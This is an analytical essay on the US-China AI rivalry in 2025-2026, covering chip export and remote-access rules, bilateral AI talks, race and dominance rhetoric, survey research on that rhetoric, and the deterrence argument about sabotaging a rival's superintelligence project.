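Lutnick's argument makes sense only if the competition lasts long enough for the United States to benefit from China's dependence. Someone who expected an AI system to settle the rivalry within a few years would not strengthen China's laboratories now in return for influence over its programmers later. Lutnick sought dominance, but the sales are hard to reconcile with a belief in a near and decisive lead.

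### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such renting supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power.

The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) announced a rule against this practice on 15 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

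The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed that accounts for the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 similar chips to train the base model for the system that made it famous in January 2025. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder for a provider to stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several sites.

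The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials saw a risk of diversion to China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The rule is a serious attempt to deny China computing power, though it came four years after the first broad chip controls. The ChinaTechNews commentary objects that it covers the hardware but not its rental, which is a little too harsh. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also applies when a data centre changes its use of the chips after buying them, and that centres already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Enforcement will still depend heavily on what exporters know about their customers' customers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would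 let the Commerce Department license remote access, but by early December the Senate had not passed it.

The same rule formally rescinded an export control on certain AI model weights. This changed little in practice because the control had been part of the abandoned AI Diffusion rule. Still, officials who thought a copied model could settle the rivalry would probably have kept the control or written a stronger one.

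The administration worried about distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones. According to IANS's *US Ahead of China in AI* (2026), Bessent said in July that the government would investigate it. Opening an investigation after Chinese companies have allegedly distilled American models on a large scale is a much milder response than the secrecy that surrounded the atomic bomb.

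### Private money and the Super Intelligence Force

Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is roughly 2 per cent of US national income, or about five times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

An official who believed an AI lead would be decisive might therefore see no need for a public crash programme, but would still care who controlled the result. If the first superintelligence could defeat any rival, the company that built it would hold that power. A government that believed this would presumably want more authority over AI laboratories than it has over other businesses. The Trump administration, however, has mostly helped the companies build faster.

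On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. It is a task force, as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) described it, although the name suggests a military branch like the Space Force that he created in his first term.

Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the force. Four officials lead it alongside their other jobs: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Their task is to coordinate the government's work on AI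 and its dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies; it does not include building an AI system.

He said the force's purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", a claim of leadership. A few days earlier, after a White House lunch with technology executives, Clayton had gone further, reporting a consensus that being a leader in AI was "the most important thing for national security". Even this ranked AI above the country's other strengths but did not suggest that it could replace them.

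### China's purchases, funds and open models

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in its H20 chip and urged companies to avoid it. A Chinese government that expected AI to settle the rivalry soon, and knew it was behind, should have welcomed both the H20 and the H200. Slowing AI development to protect Huawei's market makes very little sense if the contest could be over by 2030, though it does make sense if the contest will last for decades.

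By contrast, the ChinaTechNews commentary cites a *New York Times* report that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, has made getting around controls on AI technology a national priority. If the report is right, China's leaders want advanced computing power badly enough to use spies. Officials could be secretly obtaining better chips while discouraging companies from relying openly on ones that Washington can cut off. But governments also steal technology that they consider merely useful, so this priority does not show that China's leaders believe an AI lead would be decisive.

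China's government has spent heavily on chips, and in May 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The fund is meant to build an industry that can supply many kinds of customers, although the spending resembles a crash programme. For AI itself, the State Council's clearest targets concern adoption, including how many people use AI agents in 2027. The government would have little reason to set such targets if it expected one laboratory's breakthrough to be decisive.

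Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which lets Americans download and study them. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described Beijing as using open-source AI to court the rest of the world. China gives up less by publishing its models than the leader would, since American laboratories already have better ones. But if Chinese officials thought they were close to a decisive breakthrough, they would probably restrict publication, so a sudden end to open releases would be worth watching for.

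Chinese leaders may be more afraid of an American advantage than hopeful about their own. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* wrote that Beijing worried that American companies might develop powerful cyber tools and deny China access, leaving Chinese telecommunications and logistics exposed. That would give the United States a dangerous military advantage, at least for a time. The contributor expected China to respond by supporting rules on misuse and crisis communication while deploying AI agents faster.

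### The talks of 2026

The two governments had held no direct talks on AI safety for two years when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, he and Xi agreed to set up an official dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. Stan noted that nothing was signed. Before the trip, an American official had described the aim as opening a conversation about whether the countries should have "a channel of communication on AI matters", as quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026).

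In early September, Chen of Reuters wrote that Bessent would lead the American side in the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. A Treasury spokesperson denied that any meeting was planned, but Roytburg reported on 24 September that the talks had taken place.

Trump was meanwhile using his strongest language about the race. When a reporter in Ireland asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (full exchange in Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Taken literally, this is close to a claim of decisive advantage, since it suggests that whoever wins AI wins everything else too. But he was answering offhand at a golf tournament, and he had approved the H200 sales nine months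 earlier. In July he had described the American lead as substantial.

Twelve days after the remark, the White House published the results of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November, and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The governments did not explain which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other. The White House said China also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", though *Qiushi* was still using the ordinary Chinese term for AI in November.

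The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent gave the only specific example, saying that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. jacquesthibs found that China's record of the meeting was short and added little detail. A week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

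A government that believed an AI lead would be decisive could still accept this limit on military AI, even without verification, because it would give up very little. Neither government is likely to want a machine to start a major operation by itself, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi had already agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to build the most powerful systems they can. Bessent said that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The incident channel is also compatible with fierce rivalry, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, at the height of the Cold War.

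Neither the US nor China has announced an agreement to cap computing power or pause the training of larger models. Such an agreement would be much stronger evidence of whether they expect an AI lead to be decisive, because a government that expected a decisive lead could accept those limits only if it trusted the inspectors.

### What else shapes conduct

The Western Journal, a conservative American outlet, published an opinion article arguing that, judging by their behaviour, neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence. The conclusion may be right, but governments often fail to act on what their leaders believe.

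Companies influence government decisions. Nvidia gains directly from sales to China and has unusually good access to the president. In November 2026, during a scandal over a customer whose chips may have reached China, Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reinstated him 11 days later. The ChinaTechNews commentary quotes the board as saying it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government", and Trump said he had felt very strongly that Huang should return. Trump may have approved H200 sales to China partly because Huang wanted him to, regardless of what he thought about the technology.

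American agencies also disagree with one another. The remote-access rule is a Commerce Department regulation, but the department, unusually, said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Lutnick over chips before playing down their differences. A policy that comes out of such disputes may not match any one official's beliefs, and the large House majority for stricter controls suggests that many legislators disagreed with the president too.

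Weak enforcement is also hard to interpret. Smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates could mean that officials did not care very much, or that they cared but had too few inspectors. China's record is similarly ambiguous, since a refusal to order H200s could be a bargaining tactic to get better chips.

Trade bargaining is evidence of how much each government values AI. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) reports that American and Chinese delegations at an unofficial dialogue in October 2025 treated tariffs, rare earths, market access and the US blacklist of foreign companies as matters for negotiation. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that chips and rare earths were part of the same negotiations in May 2026, though the two issues did not progress together. Trump and Xi were also discussing lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods and expected to meet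 again in Miami in December.

No published document shows that Trump approved H200 chip sales to China in return for rare earths. If he made that trade, he gave up some of the American lead in computing because American factories depended on metals that China controlled. China would then have used another strength to offset that lead, which a rival can do against a competitive advantage but not against a decisive one.

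## How each side reads the other's words

Chinese and American officials read what the other government publishes, and they can also watch what it sells, funds and signs. When an American official writes about winning to persuade Congress, readers in Beijing see it the same day and may take it as a plan for dealing with China. Chinese drafters in 2017 wrote mainly for ministries and provinces, but they had foreign readers too.

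### Four audiences

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who called it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. One of the article's examples is from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public funds to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though better language models would probably have pushed it up even without warnings about China.

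Companies also use the race to argue against regulation. OpenAI's proposals for the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright limits on training data. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that every month of extra speed helps national security more than oversight could by reducing dangers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

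The language of winning can support opposite policies on chip sales. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China does not get powerful AI first, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

The US has urged its allies to regulate AI lightly and buy American. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI for surveillance and propaganda. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group expects middle powers to respond by trying to build AI outside the rivalry.

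American officials seldom address China directly in these texts, but Chinese readers have the most reason to study them.

### One cycle, from 2017 to 2026

In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS responded to the 2017 Plan by placing the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". In an official report in 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that a "constellation of AI plans" guided China, and inferred from them that Beijing expected AI to "fundamentally reshape military and economic competition". The web summary of the relevant chapter does not name the 2017 Plan, though it was the most prominent of these plans.

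The Commission called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. *WIRED* later credited the October 2022 controls to officials including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Commission. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, key members of the Biden administration became more concerned about AGI, and that the idea that the first country to reach it could seize lasting dominance became popular in US policy circles. The administration's published texts never made that claim. If the account is right, it lends some support to Chinese analysts who suspected that the published reasons for American policy were incomplete.

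Trump then made dominance the stated goal. Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. By this account, which is a single second-hand remark, the line weakened the Chinese officials and researchers whom Americans worried about AI safety would most want to succeed.

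By September 2026, some Chinese commentators saw even American calls for restraint as attempts at containment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies to slow down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had answered that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under Party control, asked Chinese experts about the dispute, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought both camps saw AI as the key to continued American hegemony.

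The experts had some evidence for their suspicion, because Amodei had also asked for stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. But by their interpretation, no American could propose a slowdown in good faith. Some Americans are equally suspicious of Chinese talk about safety. On a panel with two Chinese scientists, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, later said that such calls played into a Chinese propaganda campaign against American data centres.

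China's military modernisation and the success of its technology companies would have worried Washington whatever the State Council had written in the 2017 Plan, so the Plan's wording alone does not explain the chip controls. The Plan did give American officials and companies a date and some ambitions to quote, which made the threat easier to explain to people who controlled budgets.

### Sentences that changed in quotation

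The Plan's goal for China to become a main world centre of AI innovation by 2030 sounded more threatening as people repeated it. Even the translators used two English versions in one article, "the world's primary AI innovation center" in the introduction by Creemers and colleagues and "premier innovation center" in Elsa Kania's section. Paul Scharre's *Killer Apps* (CNAS, 2019) shortened the goal to becoming "the global leader in AI by 2030", although the article criticised the idea of an AI arms race. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

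Several countries can have major innovation centres, but one country can overtake another only if the other falls behind. OpenAI may have had other evidence of what China's leaders wanted, but the date it gave matches the Plan's, and the Plan does not mention the United States.

Scharre's article begins with probably the best-known claim by a head of state that AI will give its leader a decisive advantage. In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. He may not have been sincere, but quoting only the first remark makes a warning about monopoly sound more like a declaration of intent.

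Chinese commentators also restate American claims in stronger terms. Johnson spoke of a competitive edge and Bessent of staying ahead, which fall in the two lowest grades of the scale from competitive advantage to decisive advantage. Ma told the Global Times that US officials "obviously aim to uphold US technological hegemony", which raises the claim to dominance. Ma exaggerated what Johnson and Bessent had said, but his description fit President Trump's call in the Action Plan for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance.

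### Research on race language

Academic work on the subject began soon after the 2017 Plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of a race itself. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict might become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Their paper was conceptual and did not measure how anyone responded to the language.

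In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) used narrative analysis of official papers from the United States, China and the European Union to reconstruct how each power describes AI, its rivals' behaviour and its own motives. The results reinforced expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China, with the EU more of a bystander that hopes to lead on norms and standards.

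They also identified status-seeking as a possible driver of the competition. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* summarises an earlier study which likewise found that governments mix economic and security interests with a desire for status. The study placed AI development somewhere between an arms race and ordinary innovation, with opportunities for cooperation that countries rarely use. Status offers another explanation for official language, because a government that wants the prestige of being first will talk about winning even if it expects no decisive advantage from being first.

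*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews academic and policy writing and traces the Cold War comparison mainly to securitisation, in which officials and commentators turn a subject into a matter of national security. It attributes this to AI's military uses and to ideological competition.

The main dispute is over whether China is in the race at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and agree that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a passage that describes the real race to AGI as one between mostly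 American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2018 paper and the research behind the Transformer article, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues provide a useful check because they found competitive narratives in the governments' own documents. The two positions are compatible if China is competing for leadership in AI but has not entered a race to superintelligence.

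Survey experiments can test how language about an AI race affects an audience, but they are rare. In a 2018 experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told all participants, who were American, that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some participants then received one of three short news articles: a security official's call to stay ahead of China, Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could end in catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. Everyone then rated two policies, more investment in military AI and cooperation with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

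The call to stay ahead had little effect. Only Musk's warning clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Participants generally supported both policies weakly, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of -0.05). Because even the comparison group had read about an arms race, the experiment cannot show how people would have answered if they hadn't. It also tested ordinary Americans, not officials in either country.

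Public support for US leadership in AI depends heavily on how surveys word the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. RAND took this as agreement that the country must win a race for dominance, but it had asked about being "the world leader", a milder goal. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered American leadership important. Among all adults, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important. Three times as many adults named China as the more advanced country as named the United States, though many were unsure.

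Winning the AI race appeals less to people when pollsters make them weigh it against safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Legislators who hear that the public wants to win should therefore ask what the public would give up to win.

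### Why a promise of permanent dominance might provoke an attack

The most serious criticism of dominance language is that it gives a rival a reason to act before it is too late. The best-known version of this argument appears in "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt had chaired the Commission that told the United States to win the AI competition. Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement six weeks earlier to tell Trump, "America Must Win the AI War."

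They argued that superintelligence could give one state lasting power over all others. A rival that saw another state close to building it could not count on catching up later, so it would have to stop the project first. It might begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The three men called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it already described relations between the leading AI powers, and they opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would try to stop it. They still wanted the United States to compete in chips and in military uses of AI, so Schmidt had not abandoned the Commission's case for competition.

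This argument depends on how permanent the lead is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country loses 2 units for each year it is behind, and would lose 10 units to retaliation if it sabotaged the leader. If the lead will last three years, the country loses 6 units by waiting, so sabotage makes no sense. If the lead will last thirty years, it loses 60. A country that gives the thirty-year lead only a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise expects three years, would lose an average of 11.4 units by waiting, slightly more than it would lose through sabotage. It might therefore sabotage the leader even though it thinks the leader's boast of a lasting lead is probably false.

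That calculation assumes sabotage works. If it had only an even chance of working, the country would need to think permanent dominance a bit more than 25 per cent likely for an attack to be worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think either country might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

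Even without war, the fear of permanent defeat could make governments careless with their own AI systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite the Cold War saying "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Rendall and colleagues write that if the idea of an AI race takes hold, China may feel compelled to join a race it has not yet entered.

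The argument is mainly about what a government builds, and a rival would want stronger evidence than a public statement before bombing a data centre. Language matters more when the physical evidence is unclear. Intelligence officers can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell from outside whether a large data centre is serving customers or training a system that its owner hopes will win the contest outright. If the owner has said it wants to be permanently unchallenged, the officers have a reason to assume it is training such a system.

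Such fears are most likely to turn into a crisis over Taiwan, because so many advanced chips are made there. Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Paul Triolo, one of the 2017 Plan's translators, warned in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that the American approach could trigger a conflict.

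### Discounted slogans and stated resolve

One reply is that governments pay little attention to each other's slogans. Chinese officials write slogans themselves and know how little some of them mean. They could also see that Trump approved sales of H200 chips five months after publishing a plan for dominance. Xi still met him in Beijing and Washington in 2026 and agreed to talks on AI. If Chinese leaders had taken "unchallenged" literally, they would have had little to discuss. This is a good reason to think the language has not brought the two countries close to conflict so far. It is less reassuring about a future crisis, when officials would have little time and might remember the most alarming sentences.

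Another reply is that stated resolve can deter a rival from starting an expensive race by convincing it that its every effort will be matched. American leaders used this logic in the Cold War, and it sometimes worked. But Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop deterrence theory, pointed out that a threat must come with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe.

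The phrase "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance gives China no assurance, because it does not specify what China could refrain from doing in order to be left alone. China also responded to the chip controls by spending more on its own chips, which suggests that American resolve has not discouraged it from competing. A narrower statement might deter China better. For example, the United States could say that it would answer an attack on its data centres with force but would not use AI to disarm China. Chinese leaders might doubt the promise not to disarm them, but they could at least weigh it against the word "dominance".
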